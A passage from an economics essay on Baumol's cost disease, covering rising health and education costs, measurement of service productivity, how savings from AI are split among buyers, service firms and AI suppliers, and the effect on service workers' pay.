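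The real income of American doctors has tripled since 1960, and the number of doctors per person has more than doubled. The figures for nurses are similar. Baumol's simple model, in which all wages rise together, does not predict pay rises this large, because average real incomes rose by only about 50 per cent over the same period. The real incomes of barbers and bus drivers hardly rose at all. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the difference in pay growth to the rising price of skill across the economy. Computer makers also hire expensive graduates, but unlike hospitals they can offset the cost with higher productivity.

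Helland and Tabarrok's account therefore combines Baumol's theory with a growing shortage of skilled workers. It fits dentists, pharmacists, lawyers and veterinarians, whose incomes roughly doubled, but it doesn't explain why doctors did so much better than other highly trained people. Limits on entry to the profession are an obvious possible explanation, although Helland and Tabarrok regard doctors' pay as the going rate for scarce skill.

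### Regulation, market power and waste

Another explanation is that regulation makes services expensive, or that hospitals and universities face too little competition to keep their prices down. Helland and Tabarrok found little connection between an industry's price growth and the amount of federal regulation that applies to it. They found a weak connection between price growth and market concentration, the four largest firms' share of sales, but it disappeared when they left out tobacco and petroleum.

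These tests could easily miss the problem in health care and education. The regulation measure is based on the text of federal rules, but states license doctors and teachers. A national concentration figure would look low for hospitals even if every town had only one. The timing is a stronger argument against monopoly as the cause. Health spending per person grew by 6.2 per cent a year in the 1960s and by less than 2 per cent a year in the years before 2019, whereas growing monopoly power should have made it speed up. Public schools, which face little competition, and colleges, which face a great deal, have also become more expensive at similar rates.

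The health economist David Cutler suggested that Americans could cut a third of health spending without harming patients. American doctors' offices employ 2.2 administrative workers per physician, twice the Canadian figure. But waste can explain rising costs only if it has grown. Helland and Tabarrok suppose that administration took 10 per cent of the roughly $1,000 spent per person in 1950 and that all other costs have since doubled. Administration would then have to make up 82 per cent of today's $10,000, which is absurd. Growth in administration may therefore explain part of the increase, but not all of it.

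Administration stayed close to 16 per cent of public colleges' spending from 1980 to 2014, while the share for buildings and equipment fell. Total spending was growing, so spending on administration grew at about the same rate as the total.

Helland and Tabarrok attribute some high prices to causes other than the Baumol effect. New York and Los Angeles pay two to ten times as much for a subway line as cities in other rich countries, and Helland and Tabarrok blame this mainly on labour contracts and a legal system that gives many parties a veto. They argue that buyers' behaviour helps to distinguish such cases from the Baumol effect. Americans complain about the cost of doctors and teachers but employ more of them per person than they used to, which makes sense if incomes are rising along with the cost, whereas they have responded to the cost of subways by making do with old ones.

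Rising income is also a rival explanation for the growth in health spending. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that as people become richer, they value an extra year of life more than extra possessions, so they choose to spend a growing share of income on health, perhaps 30 per cent or more by 2050. Helland and Tabarrok object that this explains why people buy more care but not why care costs more. Local oil booms provide a test because they raise incomes without making factories more productive. In a study of these booms, health spending rose by a smaller percentage than income.

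### Do colleges spend whatever they can raise?

For universities, the main competing theory is the revenue theory published in 1980 by the economist Howard Bowen, not Baumol's co-author William Bowen. Kimball (2018), in *Cost Escalation in U.S. Higher Education*, treats the revenue theory and the cost disease as rival explanations of the same long rise in costs. *Baumol and Bowen Cost Effects in Research Universities* (Martin, Hill and Waters, 2012) lists the revenue theory's five "laws". Colleges pursue excellence, prestige and influence; they can always find another worthwhile way to spend money; they raise all they can; they spend all they raise; and their spending therefore keeps growing.

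If Bowen was right, higher productivity in teaching would not make a degree cheaper. A university that needed fewer hours to prepare and mark its courses would spend the savings on research, new staff or better facilities. Martin and colleagues make the same assumption in their accounting, where a rise in cost per student means that the savings from higher productivity must have gone to something else. Students might gain from what the university bought, but not through lower fees.

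A pure cost disease should raise real cost per student steadily. At colleges it was instead roughly flat in the 1930s and 1940s, doubled between 1950 and 1970 as public money flowed in, and fell slightly until the early 1980s, which seems to favour Bowen. Archibald and Feldman reply that the productivity growth that drives the cost disease also slowed in the 1970s. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 3.0 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 1.8 per cent from 1973 to 1981, which put less upward pressure on wages elsewhere. Graduates' earnings fell, and professors' real salaries at public four-year universities dropped by almost 25 per cent between 1970 and 1982. Many new students also went to two-year colleges, which cost less per student.

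Since both theories can explain the history, Archibald and Feldman tested whether college costs behave like the prices of other services. They divided the years from 1949 to the mid-1990s into four-year intervals and ranked 69 product categories by how closely their prices followed cost per student. Of the 69 categories, 39 were services, but services took eighteen of the top twenty places, including those of dentists, lawyers and physicians. If twenty categories were chosen at random, at least eighteen would be services about three times in 10,000.

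The test is less decisive than the probability suggests. One of the eighteen services is higher education itself, measured by list price, and two are housing rents, which involve little labour. Schools, which should closely resemble colleges, came 36th. The result is evidence against the idea that college costs follow a unique pattern, but it does not measure how much of the increase comes from wages. Archibald and Feldman acknowledge that they could not test Bowen's theory directly. They also point out that selective universities turn away applicants who would pay, and so do not raise all the money they can.

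Martin and colleagues tried to measure Baumol and Bowen effects at 137 public and 60 private research universities between 1987 and 2011. They counted market pay and benefits as Baumol effects, and staffing decisions, revenue and governance as Bowen effects. The Bowen effects were larger than the Baumol effects at both public and private universities, before and after the 2008 financial crisis. When revenue became tight after 2008, universities reversed some of their earlier declines in productivity, as Bowen's theory predicts.

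The method Martin and colleagues use probably overstates the support for Bowen's view that higher revenue drives up universities' costs. A non-profit university spends roughly what it takes in, so its revenue and costs rise together whichever comes first. A university that raised tuition because lecturers had become more expensive would look like one that found new money and then spent it. Using the previous year's revenue reduces this problem only a little, because revenue and costs both change slowly.

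Tuition can also rise faster than cost. The competing explanations that Blanchard and Donahue (2020) list include the "Bennett hypothesis", that federal student aid lets colleges charge more, and the replacement of falling state support with tuition. Helland and Tabarrok report that the average student's share of costs at public institutions grew from about 50 to nearly 75 per cent between 2000 and 2015. If the cost of educating each student had stayed the same, the student's bill would still have risen by about half, and the saving would have gone to taxpayers.

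Baumol's theory best explains why college costs have risen for so long alongside those of other skilled services. Bowen's theory better explains bursts of spending and the growing number of staff per student, which Baumol's does not cover because it is about the price of a fixed lesson.

### How statisticians measure a service

These tests depend on statistics for output, which are much harder to collect for services than for steel. When a service has a market price, statisticians generally divide total spending by a price index. If spending on lawyers rises by 5 per cent and the index by 3, they record about 2 per cent more legal work. The index should follow the price of the same service over time, but a will or a hospital stay changes from year to year, and even the buyers often cannot judge its quality. If lawyers draft better wills for a higher fee and statisticians count the whole increase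 as inflation, the statistics understate both output and productivity.

The output of state schools, police forces and many public hospitals has no market price, so statisticians have traditionally valued it at the cost of its inputs. Suppose a school employs 20 teachers at $60,000 each, which puts its output at $1.2 million. If their pay rises by 3 per cent, spending rises to $1.236 million, but statisticians remove the effect of the pay rise and still record output of $1.2 million. Now suppose that software allows 15 teachers to achieve the same results for the same pupils. Recorded output falls by a quarter, and recorded output per teacher stays the same.

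Under this convention, labour productivity in teaching cannot rise. Zero growth in such a service is an assumption, so using it as evidence for the cost disease would be circular. Some countries instead count pupils taught or patients treated. Measured productivity can then change, but the count treats a good lesson and a bad one as equal, and measured productivity rises if a school puts 40 pupils in a class.

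Some errors in measuring service output don't matter for the cost disease. If statisticians always miss a tenth of a service's output, their estimate of its growth is still correct. They understate growth only if the share they miss rises, for example because quality improves steadily and the index ignores it.

Helland and Tabarrok calculate that the ratio of manufacturing productivity to productivity in health, education and government services rose sixfold between 1950 and 2010, and argue that the gap is too large and too steady to be a measurement error. But the convention of measuring government output by its inputs must account for some of the gap in government services. Helland and Tabarrok's finding that pharmaceutical productivity fell while drug prices rose is also suspicious, because the same pattern would appear if the statistics missed improvements in medicines.

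In education, there is less sign of hidden improvement. American 17-year-olds' maths scores changed by only about 3 per cent between 1978 and 2012, while real spending per pupil roughly doubled. College students take longer to finish a four-year degree than they did in the 1970s. But test scores leave out a good deal. David Card and Alan Krueger found that pupils with fewer classmates per teacher earned more later in life, a benefit that test scores and pupil counts do not measure.

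### What it costs to treat a heart attack

Quality adjustment makes the largest difference in medicine, and heart attack treatment is the standard example. *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (Cutler, McClellan and colleagues, 2001) compares two kinds of price index. A service price index follows the price of a fixed list of services, such as a day in hospital or a bypass operation. A cost-of-living index is based on the idea that patients want health rather than hospital days. It measures how much money people would need, with today's care and prices, to be as well off as they were with the old care and prices.

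The data come from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Medicare spent an average of $11,483 on a patient in the year after a heart attack in 1984 and $18,165 in 1994, an increase of $6,682 in 1991 dollars. Over that decade, patients' life expectancy after an attack rose from five years to six.

To compare the two changes, Cutler and colleagues put a money value on the additional year. Research on what people accept for dangerous work and pay for safety devices suggests $75,000 to $150,000 a year for someone in the prime of life. They chose a cautious $25,000 because the patients were old and ill. After discounting, which gives less weight to benefits in the distant future, the additional life was worth $21,597. The net gain was

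$21,597 − $6,682 = $14,915

They divided this by $107,000, the present value of what an older person would consume in the five years of life expected in 1984. The result is a 14 per cent fall over the decade, or about 1.5 per cent a year. By this measure, treating a heart attack became cheaper even though the bill rose by more than half. Cutler and colleagues found that conventional price indexes applied to the same treatments rose about 3 per cent a year faster than general inflation.

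The index falls by 0.2 per cent a year if a year of life is valued at $10,000, and by 13.7 per cent if it is valued at $100,000. It falls for any value above about $7,700. The calculation also attributes the whole additional year to medical care, although patients may have lived longer partly because they smoked less or ate better. At $25,000 a year, treatment needs to account for about a third of the improvement for the patient to be better off. Survivors' health also improved, and including this makes the index fall slightly faster, by 1.7 per cent a year.

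The calculation shows a large gain for patients, but hospital spending did not fall. Medicare and the taxpayers who support it paid the additional $6,682, most of which went to more and different treatment rather than a higher price for the same treatment. Cutler and colleagues warn that the fall in the index does not justify cutting pensions, since people who live longer need more money. A nurse's hour can become more expensive, as Baumol predicted, while drugs and devices from the progressive sector make each hour more useful.

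Later studies extended the method to many conditions. Dunn, Hall and Dauda (2022), in *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?*, used more than 8,000 studies of how much health various treatments provide for their cost. Official statistics show American medical prices rising by 0.53 per cent a year relative to general inflation between 2000 and 2017, or about 9 per cent in total. After adjusting for quality, Dunn and colleagues found that these relative prices fell by 1.33 per cent a year, or about 20 per cent in total.

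These figures conflict with Helland and Tabarrok's claim that no one thinks health care productivity is growing nearly as fast as manufacturing productivity. By their own figures, the relative price of American consumer goods roughly halved between 1950 and 2016, a fall of about 1 per cent a year. Quality-adjusted medicine became cheaper at least as fast after 2000, though the periods differ and goods indexes do not value benefits in the same way. The quality adjustment comes from treatment innovations, so it provides little evidence about routine nursing. Marginal Revolution's *Are quality-adjusted medical prices declining for chronic disease?* (2019) summarises a similar result for type 2 diabetes. In a study of 123,548 people with the disease in four health systems, the value of longer survival exceeded the added cost in each system.

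### Was the disease cured?

In the early 2000s, Triplett and Bosworth, two economists at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, declared Baumol's disease "cured". Their *Services Productivity in the United States* explains that they did so because output per hour was growing as fast in services as in the rest of the economy. American output per hour had grown by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995, and the rate then doubled. Bosworth and Triplett (2003), in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, found that productivity sped up across a broad range of services. Information technology was a large part of the reason, and services accounted for 80 per cent of its contribution to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2001, according to Triplett and Bosworth's *Productivity in the U.S. Services Sector*.

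Triplett and Bosworth's evidence contradicts the idea that services as a group must hold back growth, but Baumol's argument was about stagnant activities, not everything statisticians call a service. The service sector also includes telephone companies and securities brokers. Brokers had the fastest productivity growth of any industry in Triplett and Bosworth's data for 1987 to 2001, as clients began placing orders online instead of by phone. Average productivity in services can therefore grow quickly even if teachers' productivity does not grow at all.

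The cure also did not last for the economy as a whole. Helland and Tabarrok cite a calculation by the economist Dietz Vollrath that the movement of resources into slower-growing industries reduced American productivity growth by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent a year, between 2000 and 2015.

Variety among services is also why Valentinyi and colleagues expect a milder slowdown than in the past. They divided services into those with fast and slow productivity growth, and found that buyers readily switch between these two groups, but not between services and goods. When theatre tickets become more expensive, for example, a household may spend more on streaming and phone service.

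In 2014 the economist Alwyn Young raised a different measurement problem, which concerns workers rather than output. Suppose 50 people work in factories and 50 in services. In each sector, the 40 people best suited to the work each produce 10 units an hour and the other ten each produce 7, for an average of 9.4. If the ten weaker factory workers move into services and still produce 7 units an hour, the average rises to 10 in factories and falls to 9 in services. Statistics would show productivity rising in factories and falling in services, although each worker produced as much as before.

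Young tested this with American defence spending, which changes how many workers an industry needs for reasons unrelated to its technology. Workers' average effectiveness fell in industries whose share of employment grew and rose in those whose share shrank. The estimates were imprecise, but Young concluded that goods and services might plausibly have had similar underlying productivity growth.

If Young is right, services became more expensive partly because people wanted more of them and employers had to hire workers less suited to the job. Helland and Tabarrok note a similar effect in education, where a growing system has to hire people less suited to teaching, but they treat it as adding to the Baumol effect. In Young's account, it would replace much of the Baumol effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show which account is right, and hiring more weak teachers would not explain why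 the pay of each teacher has risen so much.

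## How a cost saving is divided between buyers, sellers and AI suppliers

When a service becomes cheaper to produce, many people expect buyers to get the saving, because rivals will undercut any firm that keeps its old price. Others expect sellers to keep it, because they own the machine and set the price. Nordhaus's estimate that consumers received at least 95 per cent of productivity gains supports the first view, but only as an average over whole industries and half a century.

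Tax theory helps to show when each view is right. A saving of $20 per unit works like removing a $20 tax, and economists have studied who bears a tax since the British engineer Fleeming Jenkin worked out the basic rules in 1871–72.

### Many competing sellers

In a competitive market, many firms sell the same service and none can influence its price. The buyers' share of a small saving is then

buyers' share = εS / (εS + εD)

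where εD is the price elasticity of demand, written as a positive number, and εS is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by one per cent. Sellers keep the rest.

To derive the rule, let s be the saving per unit. A firm that charges p now does as well as one that charged p + s before, so sellers offer the quantity S(p + s), and the market balances when

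D(p) = S(p + s)

If s rises by a small amount ds, the price changes by dp. Demand and supply stay equal only if D′·dp = S′·(dp + ds), where D′ and S′ are their slopes. The price therefore falls by S′/(S′ − D′) per dollar saved, which is the rule above written with slopes instead of elasticities.

If the elasticity of supply is 2 and that of demand is 0.5, buyers get 2/2.5, or 80 per cent, of the saving. If sellers can hardly expand and the elasticity of supply is only 0.2, buyers get 29 per cent. The side that responds less to price gains more. Clients who cannot do without a service benefit most because they don't want much more of it when the price falls. Firms that can now produce more cheaply compete for the same number of clients, and the price falls until most of the saving has gone to buyers.

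The division also depends on how much time has passed. In the first months after a saving, the number of trained staff limits how much firms can sell, so supply is inelastic. Over several years, new firms can open and existing ones can grow. If they can all do so at the same unit cost, supply becomes very elastic and buyers get nearly all of the saving.

### A single seller

Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, extended Jenkin's rules to markets with little competition. For a monopolist, the pass-through ρ is

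ρ = 1 / (1 + (εD − 1)/εS + 1/εms)

Here εS describes how quickly the cost of an extra unit rises as the monopolist produces more. If every unit costs the same, the middle term disappears. The last term depends on how curved demand is, measured by εms, the elasticity of marginal surplus. Marginal surplus is what existing buyers gain when the seller lowers the price enough to sell one more unit. When demand is a straight line, εms equals 1, so a monopolist whose units all cost the same passes on half of a saving.

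A monopolist, however, gains more than the remaining half. It had already chosen its most profitable price, so a slightly different price hardly affects its profit, and it gains the full amount of a small saving on every unit sold. Buyers gain too, because the lower price also brings in customers whom the old price kept out. For each dollar the seller gains, buyers gain ρ dollars.

In a hypothetical town, a program cuts the cost of preparing a tax return from $40 to $20. Demand for returns is P = 100 − Q, so nobody buys one at $100 and each dollar off the price brings in one more customer.

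With many competing preparers, the price equals unit cost, so it falls from $40 to $20 and the number of customers rises from 60 to 80. Consumer surplus is the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price, so it grows from 60 × 60/2 = $1,800 to 80 × 80/2 = $3,200. Buyers gain $1,400, and preparers make no profit before or after.

A monopolist facing this demand charges the price halfway between $100 and its unit cost, so the price falls from $70 to $60 and the number of customers rises from 30 to 40. Profit rises by $700, from 30 × $30 = $900 to 40 × $40 = $1,600. Consumer surplus rises by $350, from $450 to $800. The buyers' gain is half the seller's, in line with the formula. The total gain is only $1,050 because the monopolist serves fewer people and so saves on fewer returns.

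Most services lie between these cases. Weyl and Fabinger use a "conduct parameter", θ, which is 1 under monopoly and 0 under perfect competition. If n identical firms each decide how many returns to prepare, taking the others' numbers as given, θ is 1/n. With straight-line demand and a constant unit cost, pass-through is 1/(1 + θ).

| Sellers | Price before | Price after | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
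|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $70 | $60 | $350 | $700 |
| Two | $60 | $47 | $622 | $622 |
| Four | $52 | $36 | $896 | $448 |
| Many | $40 | $20 | $1,400 | $0 |

Two firms are enough for buyers to gain as much as sellers do, provided that both have the program and do not collude.

A monopolist's customers can gain more from a cost saving than the monopolist does. If the elasticity of demand is 2 at every price, a monopolist charges twice its unit cost, so a saving of $20 lowers the price by $40 and buyers gain twice as much as the seller. Weyl and Fabinger expect demand to curve this way for niche products that some people value far more than others do. They expect sellers to pass on less of a saving when a product saves everyone about the same amount of money, as a routine tax return might. Economists rarely know how demand curves for a particular service, so a claim that a monopolist will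 keep most of a saving is usually a guess about that curve. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer 2021) corrects Weyl and Fabinger's formulas for extra supply from outside the market and for charging different groups different prices, but the pass-through rules above do not depend on those formulas.

### Early adopters and the firms that copy them

The competitive example assumed that every preparer got the program at once. If one firm gets it first, its rivals still need $40 to cover their costs, so the first firm can charge just under $40, take all 60 customers and earn nearly $1,200. Buyers gain almost nothing. When a second firm gets the same program, the two undercut each other until the price reaches $20. The first firm's profit disappears, and buyers gain $1,400.

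A real firm could not serve the whole town in its first year. The next table shows how many returns adopters have the staff and offices to prepare as the program spreads.

| Returns adopters can prepare | Price | Adopters' profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $40 | $600 | $0 |
| 60 | $40 | $1,200 | $0 |
| 70 | $30 | $700 | $650 |
| 80 | $20 | $0 | $1,400 |

The price stays at $40 while some customers still need a preparer who uses the old method, because that preparer has to charge $40. Adopters charge the same and keep the saving. Once adopters can serve everyone willing to pay $40, they have to lower the price to fill their remaining capacity, and the gain quickly passes to buyers. A fee survey taken when adopters prepared half of all returns would show no pass-through, although buyers would later receive the entire gain.

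The profit from a head start is also why firms adopt early. A firm that spends heavily on building its own program needs its lead to last long enough to recover the money. If rivals can rent an equally good program a month later, few firms would build their own. Most professional firms rent AI, which suggests that their leads will fade faster than they did with machines that took years to design and install. A firm with private records that improve the program may keep its lead for longer.

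### Licences, contracts and fixed prices

Entry rules such as licensing can let sellers keep a saving. Suppose the town's licensed preparers can complete only 30 returns in total. The price is $70 because only 30 people will pay that much. If a program saves $20 of office costs on each return but none of the preparers' time, they still complete 30 returns, the price stays at $70, and they keep the whole $600. If it also halves their time per return, they can complete 60, and competition among them pushes the price down to $40. Buyers then gain $1,350 and the preparers $300. Licensing therefore blocks pass-through to buyers most when the technology cuts other costs but doesn't save licensed workers' time.

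Switching costs are what a client loses by changing firms, such as the time spent explaining its business to a new accountant. If avoiding that loss is worth $10 to the client, its current preparer can charge $10 more than a rival would, $50 instead of $40. When every firm gets the program, the price falls from $50 to $30, so the client receives the full $20 saving but still pays the extra $10. Switching costs do more to slow the spread of a technology than to change who gets the saving, because an early adopter has to charge less than $30 to win a client from a firm willing to cut its fee to its cost of $40.

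How a firm bills determines who receives the saving first. The audit firm in the earlier example charged $8,000 for 100 hours, or $80 an hour. If it bills by the hour and a program halves the hours, its bill drops to $4,000, although the audit still costs $4,500 to produce. The client gains $4,000, more than the whole $2,500 saving, and the firm loses $500 on each audit until it raises its rate to at least $90 or agrees a fixed fee. Hourly billing therefore gives a firm a reason not to use the program. Under a fixed fee of $8,000, the firm keeps the full $2,500 until the client renegotiates, as some clients already have. Competition between firms still determines the terms of the next contract.

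Price regulation replaces this bargaining. If a regulator fixes the price of a return at $40 and unit cost falls to $20, preparers keep $1,200 a year until the next review, or up to $6,000 in total if reviews are five years apart. If the regulator cut the price as soon as costs fell, buyers would gain at once, but preparers would have no reason to look for savings.

### The supplier's share

The example has so far treated the program as free, but in practice another company owns it and charges for it. If that company is the only supplier, and the alternative is the old $40 method, it can charge preparers up to $20 a return. At that fee, the preparers' unit cost and price both stay at $40, and the supplier collects $1,200 from 60 returns. Buyers gain nothing, even if the preparers compete fiercely.

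The next-best program limits what the supplier can charge. Suppose a weaker program is free and cuts the unit cost to $30. Preparers will then pay at most $10 a return for the better one. At that fee, the price of a return falls to $30, the supplier collects $700 from 70 returns and buyers gain $650. If two suppliers offer equally good programs, the licence fee falls towards the cost of running them and buyers get the $1,400.

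*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models this three-way division for local service firms such as law practices and design studios. Each line of business has one established firm and rivals that have no specialist team and resell a generic AI service. The rivals compete with one another, so they charge only what they pay the AI supplier. If that is $100 a job, and the established firm's work is worth one and a half times as much to clients, the firm can charge up to $150. At $151, all its clients would switch to the generic service because it would be better value. Clients spend a fixed sum on each kind of service, so a lower price would bring in no extra revenue, and the firm charges exactly $150.

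If the firm also uses AI and pays the supplier $30 a job, it keeps $120, or 80 per cent of its revenue, to cover salaries and profit. If the supplier then halves its prices, the generic service falls to $50 and the firm's highest possible price to $75. The firm's AI bill falls to $15, so it still keeps 80 per cent of its revenue. Clients save $75 a job, although the firm's costs fell by only $15. When the supplier instead adds a markup to recover the cost of training its model, the firm's AI bill and highest possible price rise in proportion, and clients pay the markup.

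In the model, buyers and suppliers therefore gain more than established sellers. But the model relies on the convenient assumption that clients spend a fixed sum, so they buy twice as many jobs when the price halves and the firm's revenue does not change. A company that needs one audit a year would still buy only one at half the price, so the audit firm's revenue would halve while its salary bill stayed the same. The cap also requires clients to know how much better the established firm's work is.

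Replacing staff with AI raises the AI supplier's share of sales in this model. Suppose the firm lets AI do most of the team's work. Its service is now worth $120 instead of $150, and it pays $60 a job for AI, so the supplier receives half of each dollar of sales instead of a fifth. The firm accepts this if it saves more in salaries than it loses in margin, which is likely when it has little business. But staff also spend their salaries on other local firms' services, while payments to the AI supplier leave the region. Banerjee and Wang show that it can then be stable either for every firm to keep its team or for every firm to automate. Each established firm earns more if all keep their teams, but once all have automated, none gains by rebuilding a team alone. Labour-saving technology can therefore leave sellers worse off as a group even though each adopts it willingly. This argument is theoretical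 and applies most strongly to a region whose firms sell mainly to local people.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, also found that sellers can lose. In their model, one AI provider serves two competing firms, which pay to adapt its system with their own data and pay again each time they use it. As computing becomes cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, but the firms' profits may fall, probably because cheaper adaptation makes it easier for each firm to match the other's quality. Policies that strengthen competition on quality always help consumers and the provider while reducing the firms' profits. Stronger competition on price can instead raise the firms' profits at the provider's expense.

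### What AI suppliers have been able to charge

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly, which suggests that suppliers are not keeping most of the gain. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games for the research organisation Epoch AI. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini model could score 75 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

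Prices fell fastest when an ability was new, by 66 per cent in the first quarter compared with 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. This premium resembles the tax preparer's lead, but it goes to the AI supplier.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the list prices of AI models from January 2025 to July 2026 and finds a much slower fall. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long. Zhu estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores and calculated how the price per token changed for a given ability. The table compares Zhu's price index with other measures.

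| What the measure follows | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Lowest cost of reaching a given test score (Roodman and Bye) | −92% |
| List price per token at a given ability (Zhu) | −40% |
| List price per token of each existing model (Zhu) | −7% |
| Average list price per token of the models on sale (Zhu) | +7% |

The first two rows differ partly because Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to do a job, while Zhu averages over the whole market. Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task fell, because the number of tokens a job needs also changes and the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. The 40 per cent estimate has a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 59 per cent, and the estimated fall is slower without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

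The contrast among Zhu's three measures matters more to a firm buying AI, because it shows that suppliers barely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, so a firm gains only if it switches models, either to get more ability for its money or to get last year's ability for less. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when several new models appeared.

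A firm that always wants the best model may not save any money. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study of benchmark costs, found that a given level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the leading models became 3 to 18 times more expensive.

 Such a firm pays more for a better product, and its supplier's bill can grow even as every older ability gets cheaper.

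Reports from later in 2026 suggest that AI suppliers had not regained power over prices, even though Zhu's index did not fall between January and July. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cutting or freezing token prices within six weeks that summer. In late November, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributed a sharp fall in token prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An economist at the payments company Ramp said that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending on it fastest.

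Over the same year, the price of renting the processors that run AI rose. Phillips concludes that selling AI costs more than it brings in and that the gap is widening. AI companies' investors may therefore be funding some of what service firms and their clients now gain, and those gains could shrink if AI companies had to cover their costs. Meanwhile, the owners of the scarce processors that AI companies rely on are gaining.

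### Prices in industries that use AI heavily

Falling AI prices help clients only if service firms lower their own prices. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, looked for an effect of AI on prices in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*. They used a Census survey to separate the top quarter of 61 private industries by AI use from the rest, and compared how price growth changed in the two groups in 2022 and 2023.

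| Industries | Price growth per year before 2022 | Price growth per year, 2022–23 | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| Others | 2.2% | 5.6% | 3.4 |

Price growth sped up in both groups, but by about 2.3 percentage points a year less in the AI-intensive industries. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The gap was 2.4 points when Highfill and Samuels defined the groups by their AI use in 2018.

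Their accounts also treat each industry's price growth as the sum of the contributions from its input prices, minus its productivity growth. Labour contributed 1.1 points less to price growth in the AI-intensive industries than in the others, and materials contributed 0.2 points less. Capital, whose price includes the return to owners, contributed about 1 point more, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. These differences nearly cancel out, so almost all of the 2.3 points corresponds to faster measured productivity growth, which is what we would see if buyers were receiving most of a saving.

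Highfill and Samuels stress that their results do not show that AI caused the difference. Inflation surged in 2022, and industries that buy few materials would have had slower price growth in those years even without AI. The AI-intensive industries spend on average about 5 per cent of their revenue on materials, compared with about a quarter for the others. The AI-intensive group also contains only 11 industries, and the data end a year after ChatGPT's release, before most firms had reorganised work around such programs.

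In contrast, Abo-Zaid's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (2026) estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American inflation between 2007 and 2025, and that the effect has grown in recent years. Both findings could be true, because Highfill and Samuels compare industries with one another, which removes anything that raises prices everywhere. Abo-Zaid's index of AI activity includes investment and data centres, whose construction uses electricity, equipment and skilled labour that other buyers also want. For example, a client could pay a little less for an audit because the auditor uses AI, but a little more for electricity because wider use of AI raises demand for it.

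## What happens to the pay of service workers

Service workers have mostly gained from rising productivity in other jobs. In Baumol's account, a music teacher who still gives one lesson an hour earns more each year because a factory or an office would otherwise hire the teacher away. Economists call the best pay a worker could get from another employer the outside offer. For many teachers, nurses and other graduates, that offer comes from office work, and software can now do a growing share of bookkeeping, programming and customer support.

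### When a machine takes the outside offer

In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, 50 give lessons and 50 work in offices, and all earn $30 an hour. Each teacher gives one lesson an hour and keeps the whole fee, so households spend $1,500 an hour on lessons.

If new software doubles what each office worker produces and employers still want all 50 workers, office pay rises towards $60 and teachers' pay rises too. This is Baumol's case, and it requires labour to stay scarce.

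If the software instead replaces ten of the office workers and all ten become teachers, there are 60 teachers. The pay for an hour of teaching is then household spending on lessons divided by 60.

| Growth in spending on lessons | Price of a lesson, and a teacher's hourly pay |
|---|---|
| None | $25.00 |
| 10% | $27.50 |
| 20% | $30.00 |
| 40% | $35.00 |

If spending doesn't rise, lessons get cheaper even though teaching is no more productive, and the $5 that a pupil saves comes out of the teacher's pay. Office employers can then pay less too, because their staff's outside offer is now $25. The wage link still works, but it passes on a fall in pay instead of a rise.

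Teachers' pay avoids falling only if spending on lessons grows as fast as the number of teachers. Whether spending grows that fast depends on who received the saving from the software and what they buy with it. Households whose insurance becomes cheaper because the insurer needs fewer clerks may spend the difference on lessons, but a software company that spends its gain on processors creates little work for teachers. In Bastani and colleagues' model, whether wages rise or fall depends on how easily the supply of capital expands.

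A displaced clerk cannot quickly become a surgeon, and in many places cannot teach in a school without a certificate. Displaced workers are therefore likely to go first into jobs that need little training, so pay would fall there first. Pay in licensed professions would come under pressure later, when students who see fewer good office jobs train as teachers or nurses instead.

Others may look for work that buyers want a person to do. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) expect buyers to pay extra for three kinds of human work: personal attention, as in therapy and tutoring; handmade or human-authored things; and judgments for which a professional is legally responsible. They cite experiments in which people valued the same object more when they thought a person had made it. But they warn that this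 premium may support few livelihoods and may not reach the women, migrants and low-paid workers who do most care work. These are predictions without wage data to support them. The town example supports the warning, since a premium for human tutors attracts more tutors, who then have to share it.

A program can also make the teachers faster. Suppose it lets them give three lessons in the time two used to take, and the price of a lesson falls from $30 to $20. A fully booked teacher still earns $30 an hour. How many hours of teaching buyers want depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy about 22 per cent more lessons, which take 18 per cent fewer hours. If it is 1, the hours stay the same, and if it is 2, they rise by half.

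When the hours fall, some teachers have to leave. If offices are hiring at $30, they can leave with little effect on the pay of those who stay. If offices are cutting staff at the same time, the surplus teachers can't find other work and will accept lower pay. Whether a program mainly shrinks a service's workforce or also lowers its pay therefore depends on whether other employers are hiring at the time.

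### The task model

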